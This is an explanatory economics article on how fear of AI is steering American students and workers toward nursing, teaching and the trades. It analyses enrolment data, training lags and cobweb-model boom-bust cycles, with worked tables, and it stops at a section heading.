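# Training lags and boom-bust cycles when workers leave occupations exposed to AI

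## Occupations, training time and exposure to AI: the background

Most skilled occupations take years to enter, so the number of people qualified to work in them changes slowly. Someone who decides this year to become a nurse or an electrician will qualify several years from now, when pay and vacancies may be quite different. This delay has become a wider concern as office workers look for jobs that artificial intelligence (AI) seems unlikely to take over.

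A 30-year-old secretary in an American office might expect to lose her job within a few years because her employer has bought software that drafts letters, books meetings and takes minutes. She might consider a nursing degree or an apprenticeship as an electrician. Both occupations pay more than the typical American job and involve physical work that software cannot do. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes people leaving office jobs for teaching, health care and the trades.

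Whether her choice turns out well depends partly on how many others make it. She judges by today's wages, and everyone who does the same in the same few years will qualify at about the same time, into a job market they couldn't observe when they enrolled. If there are enough of them, a shortage of electricians could turn into a surplus, with lower pay and longer job searches. New applicants would then stay away, and a few years later the shortage could return. Economists have a model of such cycles, and several occupations have been through something like them. It is still unclear how far fear of AI could cause such cycles, and what governments, colleges and workers could do about them.

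*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) counts 6.1 million American workers, mostly clerical and administrative, whose occupations combine high exposure to AI with poor means of adapting to a job loss. If one in twenty of them retrained as an electrician, 305,000 people would enter an occupation that had 821,000 jobs in 2025 and for which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Electricians*, projects about 72,700 openings a year. They would fill every opening for more than four years. The Bureau's *Registered Nurses* projects 189,100 openings a year for registered nurses, which the same number of people would fill for only about nineteen months. Nobody forecasts a movement of that size into one trade, but the example shows that a small share of a large group can far exceed the yearly openings in a small occupation.

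### Exposure, displacement and shelter

*AI exposure* is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. Researchers usually calculate it as the share of the occupation's tasks for which an AI system has relevant capabilities. Manning and Aguirre describe a version by Eloundou and colleagues that counts a task as exposed if a GPT-4-class language model could double a worker's productivity at it. By that test, drafting letters would probably count as an exposed task for a secretary, but showing a visitor to the right office would not.

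A high exposure score does not by itself predict job loss. AI may reduce the need for workers by taking over some tasks, but it may also create new tasks that people do better, or make a service cheaper so that customers buy more of it. Manning and Aguirre conclude that exposure is often necessary but not sufficient for AI to displace workers. Exposure is a better guide to who uses AI. They cite a correlation of roughly 0.67 between occupations' predicted exposure and workers' observed adoption, though an employer whose workers use AI heavily may hire more people or fewer. Equitable Growth notes in *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* that the scores also vary with the method of calculation.

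A *displaced worker* is someone who has lost a job because the work itself has gone. A secretary whose firm abolishes her post is displaced, but one who is fired for lateness or quits because she is worried about losing her job is not. *Worker Displacement* (2026), the official US count from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, includes wage and salary workers aged 20 or over who lost jobs because their workplace closed or moved, their employer had too little work for them, or their position or shift was abolished. By that definition, 7.4 million people lost jobs between 2023 and 2025, of whom 3.3 million had held them for at least three years. These figures don't show how many losses were due to AI, because the survey doesn't list technology as a reason. The count also leaves out young people who were never hired.

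A *shelter occupation* is one that people enter because they think, perhaps wrongly, that AI is unlikely to replace its workers soon. Electrical work is a good example of why people believe this. Most of the job happens inside particular buildings, occasionally in cramped spaces, and the spread of AI may even increase demand for it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects data centres to raise demand for electricity, and so for people who can connect new equipment to the grid. It projects 9% more electricians' jobs in 2035 than in 2025, compared with 3% more jobs across all occupations. Even if such a forecast is sound, it can also attract other people who are looking for a shelter occupation.

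### Stocks, flows and the length of training

The *stock* of an occupation is everyone working in it, and the *flow* is the people who enter or leave in a year. A modest change in the stock can require a large change in the flow. If the number of electricians had to grow by an extra 5% in one year, about 41,000 more people would have to enter the occupation, which is more than half of a normal year's openings.

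Most openings replace people who leave. Electricians' jobs are projected to grow by about 7,600 a year, so some 65,000 of the 72,700 yearly openings come from retirement and moves to other work. That implies an *exit rate*, the share of an occupation's workers who leave it each year, of about 8%. The same calculation gives about 5% for registered nurses and, using Bureau of Labor Statistics figures from *Nursing Assistants and Orderlies*, about 13% for those two jobs together. A high exit rate shrinks a surplus of workers quickly. With no new entrants, a 10% surplus would disappear in little more than a year among electricians and in nearly two among nurses. In practice it would take longer, because people already in training would keep entering the occupation.

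The *training lag* is the number of years between choosing an occupation and being qualified to work in it. A student who starts a four-year nursing degree in September 2027 and qualifies in 2031 has a lag of four years. The table below shows common American training routes. The figures for nurses and electricians come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, as do the pay figures, which are medians. The figure for nursing assistants is the federal minimum, from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for approval of a nurse aide training and competency evaluation program* (2009). The time to an engineering degree is the median for bachelor's degrees in all subjects, from the National Center for Education Statistics. The time to a doctorate comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*.

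| Occupation | Usual route | Typical length | Median pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing assistant | State-approved course and competency exam | At least 75 hours | $42,260 |
| Registered nurse | Associate degree and licence exam | 2–3 years in older official guidance, 4 in the 2025 edition | $97,550 (all routes) |
| Registered nurse | Bachelor's degree and licence exam | 4 years | $97,550 (all routes) |
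| Electrician | Paid apprenticeship; licence in most states | 4–5 years | $63,190 |
| Electrical or electronics engineer | Bachelor's degree | 52 months from first enrolling | $125,040 |
| Researcher with a doctorate | Doctorate, after a bachelor's degree | 5.7 years from starting the doctoral programme; 7.3 from starting graduate school | – |

A nursing assistant can complete the federal minimum training in two weeks of full-time study, and the states that require more do not require much more. PHI's *Nursing Assistant Training Requirements by State* lists a requirement of 120 hours in Virginia, West Virginia and Wisconsin. Because training is so short, entrants know roughly what wage they will earn, so they rarely make the mistakes that a long training lag makes possible. However, the job pays less than the median for all American workers, which was $50,980.

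An older edition of the government's profile, *Registered Nurses*, gives the length of an associate degree in nursing as two to three years. The 2025 edition gives four, the same as for a bachelor's degree, perhaps to allow for preparatory courses and part-time study. Shapiro, Dundar and colleagues (2016), in *Time to Degree*, found that people who earned an associate degree in any subject in 2014–15 had been enrolled for 3.3 years on average, compared with 5.1 for a bachelor's degree. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of job requirements, *Registered Nurses*, 61.7% of registered nurses in 2025 were in jobs where the requirement was an associate degree, though hospitals in particular may ask for a bachelor's.

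Apprentice electricians, unlike students, work while they learn, typically for 2,000 paid hours a year. The secretary would still have an income, though a smaller one than a qualified electrician's. She would also work on building sites from the first year, so a surge of apprentices begins to affect the trade well before any of them is licensed. At the long end of the range, the median engineer with a doctorate finished it 7.4 years after the bachelor's degree. Someone who enters college meaning to follow that path has to guess what the job market will be like eleven or twelve years later.

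### Students, young workers and displaced workers

People give up very different amounts for the same training, depending on their stage of life. An eighteen-year-old student choosing a field gives up the least. She was going to study something anyway, so if she chooses nursing over accounting, she mainly gives up a career in accounting. According to the National Center for Education Statistics, half of the graduates who finished a bachelor's degree by age 23 did so within 45 months of first enrolling. Her main risk is bad timing, since she chooses a field based on wages that she will not earn for at least four years.

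Young workers who change occupations, like the secretary, lose wages and pay tuition unless they find a paid apprenticeship. A degree in another field can shorten training, because some nursing schools run accelerated programmes for people who have one. The secretary could keep her income by studying in the evenings, but her training would take longer. She has some reason to move while she still has a job. Manning and Aguirre cite a study by Kletzer and Fairlie in which young men who lost their jobs earned 18.3% less at first and 9.1% less after five years.

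Workers displaced in mid-career cannot choose when to retrain. They need income at once and have fewer years to recover the cost of training. An electrician who starts an apprenticeship at 22 can expect to work for nearly four decades after qualifying, compared with perhaps ten years for one who starts at 50. Among workers displaced between 2023 and 2025 from jobs they had held for at least three years, 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54 were back in work by January 2026, but 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64 were. Older job losers are also less likely to retrain, relocate or change occupation, and one study that Manning and Aguirre cited found that their earnings fell by more than twice as much as those of younger workers. Older students also take longer to complete degrees, often because they leave and return. The median graduate aged 30 or over had first enrolled 162 months earlier.

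Manning and Aguirre rated 356 occupations on their workers' ability to adapt, using workers' savings, the transferability of their skills, the density of suitable jobs where they live, and the share aged 55 or over. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million were in occupations that scored above the median. Web designers and secretaries are both highly exposed, but web designers have a much higher estimated ability to adapt (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). These scores describe whole occupations, so they may be much too low for a 30-year-old secretary with savings and no dependants, and much too high for a 58-year-old web designer with a mortgage.

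### Limits on entry

Workers who want to switch occupations often need training, a licence or a sponsor first. A nurse must graduate from an approved programme that includes supervised clinical work and then pass an exam, so the number of new nurses cannot exceed the number of places in those programmes. Most states also test and license electricians. An apprentice also needs a contractor, union or other sponsor willing to take her on, and employers, for their own reasons, take many trainees in some years and few in others. In *Workforce in motion*, a study by the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimated that roughly 85% of growing jobs in the United States require a credential or certificate. They expect about 11 million workers in declining occupations, with a range from six to 16 million, to need new occupations over the next decade, and think that only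 about one in seven could move with little or no retraining.

Evidence from Germany suggests that these barriers change how an occupation responds to rising demand. *Automation will continue to displace workers* (Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique, 2026) uses several decades of labour-market data to estimate how much employment in each of 126 occupations grows when pay there rises, and checks its model against changes between 1985 and 2010. Employment in health care and education barely responded to pay, so the economists project that automation will raise pay in those fields without adding many workers. They expect employment in interior construction to respond much more readily. Displaced workers may also struggle to move because the jobs most like their old ones tend to decline at the same time.

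Germany trains and licenses workers differently from the United States, so the ranking of occupations may not carry over exactly, but the mechanism probably does. Where the number of training places is fixed, extra applicants lengthen the queue without enlarging the workforce, and high pay keeps attracting more of them. This protects an occupation from a sudden glut, but patients wait for care and schools turn applicants away. Some of those applicants will try occupations that are easier to enter, so a bottleneck in nursing could add to the crowding there.

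## Who is leaving AI-exposed fields, and where they are going

The clearest sign of movement so far is in what American students choose to study. Between fall 2025 and fall 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell 12.4% at four-year colleges and 12.3% at two-year colleges, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), which uses records that colleges submit. Enrolment in health majors rose 6.2% and 4.3% respectively. Total enrolment rose only 0.2%, so these changes mostly reflect students choosing different subjects.

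Computing enrollment had already fallen in the previous academic year. The table below compares the new figures with those for fall 2025 (National Student Clearinghouse, *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education*, 2026) and spring 2026 (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, *Final Spring Enrollment Trends*, 2026; CC Daily, *Certificate programs continue to lead enrollment growth*, 2026). Figures marked (p) are early estimates from the National Student Clearinghouse's *Preliminary Fall Report Shows Steady Undergraduate Enrollment Growth* (2025). Each figure is the change from the same term a year earlier. Fall 2025 and spring 2026 cover mostly the same students, so their changes should not be added together.

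| Programme | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 | Fall 2026 (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, four-year colleges | −8.1% | −8.4% | −12.4% |
| Computing, two-year colleges | −5.8% (p) | −11.2% | −12.3% |
| Computing, graduate | −14.0% | – | −10.4% |
| Health, four-year colleges | – | about +6% | +6.2% |
| Health, two-year colleges | +7.7% | +7.1% | +4.3% |
| Health, graduate | +2.0% | – | +2.0% |
| Mechanics and repair, two-year colleges | +10.4% (p) | +9.8% | – |
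| Engineering technologies, two-year colleges | +8.3% (p) | – | – |

The fall 2026 estimates will change, because only about 46% of institutions had reported when they were made (Palmer and Knott, 2026, *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*). A year earlier, estimated growth in total enrolment dropped from 2.0% in the early data to 1.0% in *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, 2026), and growth in undergraduate certificates dropped from 6.6% to 1.9%. Estimates for single subjects changed proportionally less. The decline in graduate computing went from 15% to 14.0%, and growth in health at two-year colleges went from 10.1% to 7.7%. The decline in computing is very probably real, though its size could shift by a few percentage points.

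Four-year colleges had about 606,000 computing students in fall 2025, some 53,000 fewer than the year before. Another fall of 12.4% would leave about 531,000, a fifth below the level of fall 2024. These totals include students in every year of their degrees, so the number of new students must have changed by a larger percentage. If a four-year programme has year groups of equal size, a 12.4% fall in one year means that the entering class is about half the size of the class that has just graduated. Dropping out accounts for little of this. Of the students who began a bachelor's degree in computer science in fall 2024, 85.0% were still in college a year later, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026). That was the lowest rate among the ten largest subjects, but only 1.3 percentage points below the rate for those who began in 2022. Employers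 will notice the missing students only around 2030, when the small class that entered in 2026 graduates.

Health gained the most students. In spring 2026, four-year colleges had about 61,000 more health students and 41,000 more engineering students than a year earlier, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Spring 2026 Enrollment Trends* (2026). Two-year colleges had 53,628 more students in health and 11,934 more in mechanics and repair, which grew by a larger percentage but from a much smaller base. If all the extra health students finished on time, they would add between 33,000 and 42,000 graduates a year. Even if all of them became registered nurses, and far from all of them will, they would fill about a fifth of the yearly openings projected for that occupation.

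Several details don't fit the idea that students are moving from computing to health. Health enrolment grew in spring 2026 for the third spring in a row. At two-year colleges its growth slowed in fall 2026, just as the decline in computing steepened, though a shortage of places in nursing schools could also have slowed it. Some students seem to have left computing for related fields. Nearly 80,000 students were studying data science or data analytics by fall 2025, in programmes that have had their own category in federal statistics only since 2020. Data science consists largely of writing code and analysing data, so it is also exposed to AI.

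Enrolment growth at community colleges is also a poor measure of how many office workers are retraining. In CC Daily's figures for spring 2026, roughly three-fifths of the growth came from 103,056 additional dual-enrolment students, who take college courses while still at high school.

### Young workers

Young people who have finished studying find it harder to get into exposed occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which processes payroll for other companies, to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The paper ranks occupations by AI exposure and splits them into five groups. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and grew by about 10% in the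 other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring and much less from workers losing or quitting their jobs. So most of the young people behind it never entered an exposed occupation, rather than leaving one, and payroll records don't show where they went instead. Some may be among the extra young workers in less exposed jobs, and others may be studying or unemployed.

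The three economists do not present the gap as an effect of AI. It shrinks when they allow for the education that occupations require, and exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records, and *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces most of that difference to the education, health care and public administration sectors. Still, by November 2022 young workers in exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to their peers, so the later fall isn't just the end of a pandemic distortion.

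Some programmes that lead to teaching and the trades have grown. Yoder reports that enrolment at Teach for America, which places graduates in schools, rose by 43% between 2022 and 2025. Applications to Teachers of Tomorrow, which trains people to become teachers without an education degree, rose by 30% in 2026. Its chief executive, Heath Morrison, said that many entrants feared AI would eliminate their previous jobs. He was describing only his own applicants, but his remark is among the few pieces of evidence linking a rise in applications directly to AI.

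The number of registered apprentices aged 24 or under rose by 20% between 2022 and 2024, but this was too early to be a response to the worst of the hiring slowdown. The rise may also have happened because sponsors wanted more trainees, not because more people applied.

### Adults who already have jobs

Adults in exposed jobs show no sign yet of leaving in large numbers. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, sorted workers in the government's monthly household survey by the AI exposure of their occupation and by AI adoption in their industry, measured as the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills. About a quarter of the labour force was above average on both, including software developers, lawyers and accountants.

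Since the end of 2022, the share of workers who change employer from one month to the next has fallen in all groups, but more among workers high on both measures. Their unemployment rate rose by just under one percentage point by May 2026, compared with 0.4 points for workers low on both. Weak hiring was again the cause, since unemployed people in this group took longer to find work while the rate of job loss changed little. People in exposed jobs may want to leave, but they have fewer places to go and good reason to keep the jobs they have. From about 2025, the share of workers who reported a change in their activities within the same job rose noticeably faster in the most exposed occupations. Job-switching among workers high on both measures showed signs of recovery in the first half of 2026.

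Job-switching measures movement between occupations imperfectly, because it includes an accountant who moves to another accounting firm and misses a secretary who keeps her job while studying nursing in the evenings. If she resigned to study full time, she would leave the labour force, and Ahn and Carollo excluded such exits from their main analysis. But college enrolment gives little sign of a rush of adults either. In fall 2026 the number of undergraduates aged 21 to 24 fell by 0.8%, and numbers in the older age groups were stable or grew more slowly than the year before.

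Ahn and Carollo class registered nurses in hospitals as above average in AI exposure and below average in adoption, because AI could help with many of their tasks but hospitals rarely ask for AI skills. People who go into nursing to escape AI may be relying on hospitals being slow to adopt it.

The difference between students and adults seems more likely to come from how much easier it is for students to change course than from different beliefs about AI's effect on jobs. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 73% of those under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The figure was 74% for people aged 30 to 49 and 72% for those aged 50 to 64.

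### Other explanations

AI is only one of several reasons students might avoid computing. Matthew Holsapple, who directs research at the Clearinghouse, attributed the 2025 decline partly to fewer international students and partly to worries about the technology job market and AI, according to The EDU Ledger.

The hiring slump in technology is the hardest of these to separate from AI. Yoder reports that some economists suspect firms of blaming AI for layoffs that correct for over-hiring during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the employment gap among young workers remained when they left out technology firms and computing occupations, and when they accounted for how strongly occupations depend on interest rates. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. A technology slump alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. These results don't show why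 students are avoiding computing, though, because news that programmers can't find work would deter them whatever the cause.

The drop in international students can explain part of the decline in graduate computing enrollment, but little of the undergraduate decline. An Institute of International Education survey of about 800 colleges found 15% fewer international graduate students and 3% fewer international undergraduates in fall 2026 (Alonso 2026, *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026*). Colleges mostly blamed visa applications (88%) and travel restrictions (70%). But in fall 2025, international undergraduate enrollment rose 3.2% while computing enrollment at four-year colleges fell 8.1%.

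New limits on federal loans to graduate students, which took effect in the 2026–27 academic year, fit the timing even less well. Graduate computing enrolment fell by 14.0% the year before the limits applied and by 10.4% in their first year. Holsapple told reporters that the enrolment data do not yet show whether the limits or other policies are affecting particular programmes.

The length of the preceding boom is probably more important. Computing enrolment had grown rapidly for about a decade, and a field that has grown so much can shrink without any new technology, as computing did after the technology crash of the early 2000s. Some students may also feel less need to major in computing. *Computer science enrollment is plunging* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes colleges that teach AI across all subjects, including the University of Florida, which enrols 14,000 students a year in more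 than 200 such courses. A psychology student who learns to build software in one of these courses would be counted as a loss to computing if she had once planned to major in it.

The trades also attract people for reasons other than AI. Axios' *Gen Z is building an AI-resistant college backup plan* (2026) cites the price of college, its doubtful payoff and the chance to run a business. The graduate job market has also been weak. Fortune (2026) reports that unemployment among new graduates was 9.5% in September 2025, the highest since 2021, and links it to growing interest in community colleges and trade schools. AI may have contributed to that weakness, so these motives can overlap with fear of AI even for someone who never mentions it.

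Nobody has measured how much each motive counts. The Clearinghouse's published totals show how many students are in each subject, but not how many former computing students went into health. Pew asked about jobs in the whole country over 20 years, and people can expect AI to destroy jobs without changing their own plans. Similarly, Barshay (2026), in *Americans may have soured on college*, found that opinions of college had changed far more than enrolment. Even one person's motives can be hard to classify. Keon Davis, whom Yoder interviewed, was studying marketing when he saw AI take over tasks from his summer internship, such as writing emails to potential customers. That was one reason he became a teacher, and he also enjoys the work.

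Students' reasons for avoiding computing affect how they respond when the job market changes. Those who avoid it because firms aren't hiring will probably return when pay and vacancies recover, but those who expect AI to do most programming within a few years may stay away even then. They may also keep enrolling in nursing after its pay has begun to fall.

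## How a training lag can produce cycles: the cobweb model

A farmer who plants potatoes in spring has to guess their autumn price, much as a student has to guess what nurses will earn in four years. Economists studied crops and livestock to work out what happens when everyone bases this guess on current prices, and decades later they applied the answer to graduates.

Poitras (2022), in *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability and Price Expectations*, traces the idea to Henry Ludwell Moore. In 1925 Moore estimated how the potato market behaves if buyers respond to this year's price and growers to last year's, and concluded that it would always return to balance. In 1930 Umberto Ricci showed that Moore's estimates implied that potato prices, once disturbed, would swing more and more widely. Jan Tinbergen and Henry Schultz published similar analyses the same year, apparently independently. Nicholas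 Kaldor supplied the name in 1934, after the cobweb-like lines that trace price and quantity from harvest to harvest on a supply-and-demand chart.

Ezekiel (1938), in *The Cobweb Theorem*, brought this work together for English-speaking readers and described its limits. By his account, the theory fits a product only if growers decide how much to produce from the price alone, they need at least one full period to change their output, and the price then adjusts until the whole supply sells. Few farm products meet all three conditions, because growers can plough a crop under and the weather affects the harvest as much as the acreage does.

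Skilled occupations arguably fit the model more closely. A four-year training lag is hard to shorten, and a student has no reason to think her own choice will move the wage. Kuehn and Salzman argue that engineers suit the model particularly well because their curriculum is long and highly prescribed, and because firms can't easily find substitutes for their skills, so a shortage may raise pay considerably. The labour economist Richard Freeman applied the model to new engineers in 1976. The National Academy of Engineering's *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* (2018) uses the founding of NASA in 1958 as its example of a jump in demand. In that example, employers complain of a shortage for about four years, people talk of a glut once the extra students graduate, and four years later engineers are scarce again.

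### The simple version: each class is the whole workforce

Whether such a swing dies out depends on two numbers. The entry response, *e*, is the percentage rise in the number of people starting training when the occupation's relative wage rises by 1%. The wage response, *b*, is the percentage fall in the wage when the workforce grows by 1%. In the simplest version of the model, each class of graduates makes up the entire workforce until the next class replaces it.

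Suppose that *e* is 1.5, *b* is 0.5, and the wage stands 20% above its long-run level. The next class is 30% larger than normal (1.5 × 20%). When it qualifies, the wage drops to 15% below the long-run level (0.5 × 30%). The low wage puts students off, the following class is 22.5% smaller than normal, and the wage rises to 11.25% above. After each lag, therefore:

next wage gap = −*e* × *b* × current wage gap

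Here *e* × *b* is 0.75, so each gap is three-quarters the size of the one before it and the swings fade. If *e* is 2.5, the product is 1.25, and the same 20% premium is followed by gaps of −25%, +31% and −39%. If the product is exactly 1, the swings stay the same size. A full swing, from high wage to high wage, takes two training lags, or eight years for a four-year degree. In this version, the length of training determines how long each swing lasts but does not affect whether the swings grow.

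All of this depends on *myopic expectations*, the belief that today's wage will still hold when training ends. In 1958, Marc Nerlove relaxed that assumption by having producers move their forecast only part of the way towards the latest price. According to Gouel's 2012 survey, *Agricultural Price Instability*, the swings then die out as long as *e* × *b* stays below 2/*w* − 1, where *w* is the fraction of the gap between the old forecast and the latest price that producers close with each revision. If they move halfway each time, the limit rises from 1 to 3. In 1961, John Muth showed that producers who forecast as well as the available information allows would not generate the cycle.

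### A workforce that lasts

Unlike a potato crop, which is eaten, engineers work for decades, so most of the workforce is already in place when each new class joins. This changes the cobweb model's results a great deal.

Let *x* be the percentage gap between the workforce and its long-run level, *d* the exit rate and *k* the training lag in years. In an occupation in balance, the normal class is just large enough to replace the people who leave, so with an exit rate of 5% it equals 5% of the workforce. A class that chose the occupation *k* years ago differs from the normal size by *e* times the wage gap of that year, and that wage gap was −*b* times the workforce gap. Adding the new class to the workers who stayed gives:

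*x*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *d*) · *x*(*t*) − *d* · *e* · *b* · *x*(*t* + 1 − *k*)

The first term is the existing gap, which shrinks a little each year as people leave. The second is the arrival of students who responded to the gap *k* years earlier, and the factor *d* in front of it distinguishes this model from the potato version. If a normal class is 5% of the workforce, a premium that makes a class 60% larger adds only 3% to the workforce.

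In this example, an occupation with 80,000 workers is in balance until employers suddenly want 100,000 at the usual wage. Training takes four years, 5% of workers leave each year, and *b* is 1, so the 20% gap raises the wage by 20%. *e* is 6, a very strong response chosen to make the swing easy to see. The table shows the resulting path, and its last column shows the workforce if *e* is 3 instead.

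| Year | Wage gap | Students starting (thousands) | Workforce (thousands) | Workforce if *e* = 3 (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +20.0% | 11.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 1 | +20.0% | 11.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 2 | +20.0% | 11.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 3 | +20.0% | 11.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 4 | +13.0% | 8.9 | 87.0 | 84.0 |
| 5 | +6.4% | 6.9 | 93.6 | 87.8 |
| 6 | 0.0% | 5.0 | 100.0 | 91.4 |
| 7 | −6.0% | 3.2 | 106.0 | 94.8 |
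| 8 | −9.6% | 2.1 | 109.6 | 97.5 |
| 9 | −11.0% | 1.7 | 111.0 | 99.5 |
| 10 | −10.5% | 1.9 | 110.5 | 100.8 |
| 11 | −8.1% | 2.6 | 108.1 | 101.5 |
| 12 | −4.9% | 3.5 | 104.9 | 101.8 |
| 13 | −1.3% | 4.6 | 101.3 | 101.8 |
| 14 | +1.9% | 5.6 | 98.1 | 101.6 |
| 15 | +4.2% | 6.3 | 95.8 | 101.3 |
| 16 | +5.5% | 6.6 | 94.5 | 101.0 |
| 17 | +5.6% | 6.7 | 94.4 | 100.6 |

The workforce stays the same size for the first four years, because the classes already in training are only large enough to replace leavers. During that time, four unusually large classes enrol. By year 6 the shortage has gone and the wage is back to normal, so students choosing that year see no reason to prefer or avoid the occupation. But the classes that started in years 3, 4 and 5 are still in training, and over the next three years they add about 27,000 people while about 16,000 leave. This growth of the workforce past its long-run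 level is the *overshoot*.

Students who started training in year 3 expected a 20% premium, but they qualify in year 7 to pay 6% below the long-run level. Those who started in year 5 do worse, since they expected a small premium and qualify when wages are at their lowest of the period. Enrolment then falls to about a third of normal, which leads to a milder shortage that peaks in year 17.

When *e* is 3, the workforce recovers more slowly from the same shortage. It passes 100,000 in year 10 and peaks less than 2% above that level. Employers wait longer for staff, but little or no glut follows.

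In this arithmetic, every student finishes and takes a job in the occupation, and the exit rate never changes. In reality, some workers put off retirement when pay is high and leave early when it is low, which would damp the swing. Temporary visas for foreign engineers, which take a year or less to arrange, would also damp it. Wages may also respond slowly, particularly downwards, and some of the surplus would then show up as unemployment.

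### When the swings fade and when they grow

A disturbance in this model has one of three outcomes, depending on *e* × *b*. If the product is small, the workforce returns to its long-run level without overshooting. If it is larger, the workforce overshoots and swings around that level, and the swings fade. If it is very large, the swings grow.

The boundaries follow from the equation. A path without overshoot shrinks by a constant fraction each year in the long run, and such a path exists only if *e* × *b* is no greater than

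(1 − *d*)^*k* × (*k* − 1)^(*k* − 1) / (*d* × *k*^*k*).

S. A. Kuruklis found the upper boundary for equations of this type in 1994, and *The Asymptotic Stability of xn+1 − a2xn−1 + bxn−k = 0* (Niamsup and Lenbury, 2008) restates his theorem. For a lag of three years or more, the swings grow once *d* × *e* × *b* exceeds the square root of 1 + (1 − *d*)² − 2(1 − *d*) cos φ, where φ is the angle between 0 and π/*k* at which sin((*k* − 1)φ) divided by sin(*k*φ) equals 1/(1 − *d*). For a two-year lag, they grow once *d* × *e* × *b* exceeds 1.

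The next table gives results for several occupations. Its last column shows how far the workforce would overshoot after a 20% shortage like the one above if *e* × *b* were 3.

| Training lag | Exit rate | Overshoot begins when *e* × *b* passes | Swings grow when *e* × *b* passes | Length of a full swing at that point | Largest surplus if *e* × *b* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5% | 4.5 | 20 | 5.8 years | none |
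| 4 years | 5% | 1.7 | 9.3 | 13.1 years | 1.8% |
| 6 years | 5% | 1.0 | 6.2 | 20.0 years | 6.7% |
| 4 years | 8% | 0.9 | 6.0 | 12.7 years | 7.1% |

Longer training makes overshoot more likely and larger, because more classes are already in training when the shortage ends. An occupation that takes two years to enter would recover from the shock without a surplus, while one that takes six would end up with nearly 7% too many workers.

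The last row uses the exit rate of electricians, about 8%. A high exit rate clears a surplus quickly once people stop enrolling, but it also makes a normal class a larger share of the workforce, so a rush of students adds more people each year. With the same four-year lag and the same responses, the second effect outweighs the first, and the surplus is about four times as large at 8% as at nursing's 5%.

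The swings also last longer than the simple version predicts. A four-year degree should produce an eight-year cycle if each class replaced the whole workforce, but with a lasting workforce the cycle takes about 13 years. *The Quiddity of the Cobweb Theorem* (Larson, 1967) describes the same pattern in pig production. Producing a pig for market takes about 12 months, so the cobweb implies a two-year cycle, but the actual cycle usually lasted about four. Larson argued that farmers respond to a high price by expanding from their current output for as long as the price stays high, rather than by choosing a particular level of output. If they adjust continuously, the cycle lasts four lags. Students' choices affect a workforce in a similar way, since each year's wage determines how many people are added to it, and the swings in the table last roughly three times the lag.

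Larson thought tree crops would show this pattern best. Lemon trees take at least four or five years to bear fruit and then stay in the ground, so he expected a cycle of about 20 years, compared with ten under the cobweb model. He considered French and Bressler's study of lemon planting one of the most dramatic confirmations of the pattern, although they had presented it as evidence for the cobweb model. A lemon grove is a closer analogy for a profession than a potato field is, because lemon trees, like trained workers, can keep producing for years.

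Swings cannot grow forever, even when the equation implies they would, because the size of the entering class has limits. With *e* at 6, a wage 17% below its long-run level would already reduce the class to zero, and colleges have a limited number of places. In models with limits of this kind, which Gouel reviews, swings that would otherwise explode stay within bounds. Some become chaotic, so two markets that start with almost identical expectations follow very different paths a few periods later.

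### How strong the responses really are

An upper threshold of 9.3 is hard to reach. If *b* is 1, a 10% wage premium would have to raise the number of people starting training by 93% in every upswing for an occupation with four years of training and a 5% exit rate to have swings that never fade.

Estimates for educated workers are much lower. In *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor*, Freeman (1982) reviewed the studies available at the time and put the response of supply to pay in specific professions at 2 to 3. He put the elasticity of substitution between more and less educated workers, which measures how readily employers swap one for the other, at 1 to 2. The wage response is roughly the inverse of that elasticity, or 0.5 to 1. Multiplying the supply and wage responses gives an *e* × *b* between 1 and 3. That range includes the point at which a four-year occupation begins to overshoot,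 but is far below the point at which its swings would grow.

The true range for a single occupation could be wider, because Freeman's substitution figures describe broad groups of workers, and pay in a narrow profession whose skills nobody else has could move much more. On the other hand, students may respond less than he thought. Bardhan, Hicks and Jaffee (2010), in *How Responsive is Higher Education?*, matched American degrees completed from 1984 to 2008 with employment in the corresponding occupations, and found only a weak response to short-term wage signals and a moderate one to longer-term employment conditions. If students mostly ignore this year's wage, there can't be much of a cobweb cycle. But degree completions also depend on how many places colleges offer, so a weak response doesn't prove that few people wanted to enrol.

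With ordinary values, the model produces a single overshoot, which is small for nursing-length training and larger where training is longer or turnover is higher. A repeating cycle would occur only if students responded unusually strongly to pay, or pay responded unusually strongly to the supply of workers.

### Telling a cobweb from an outside shock

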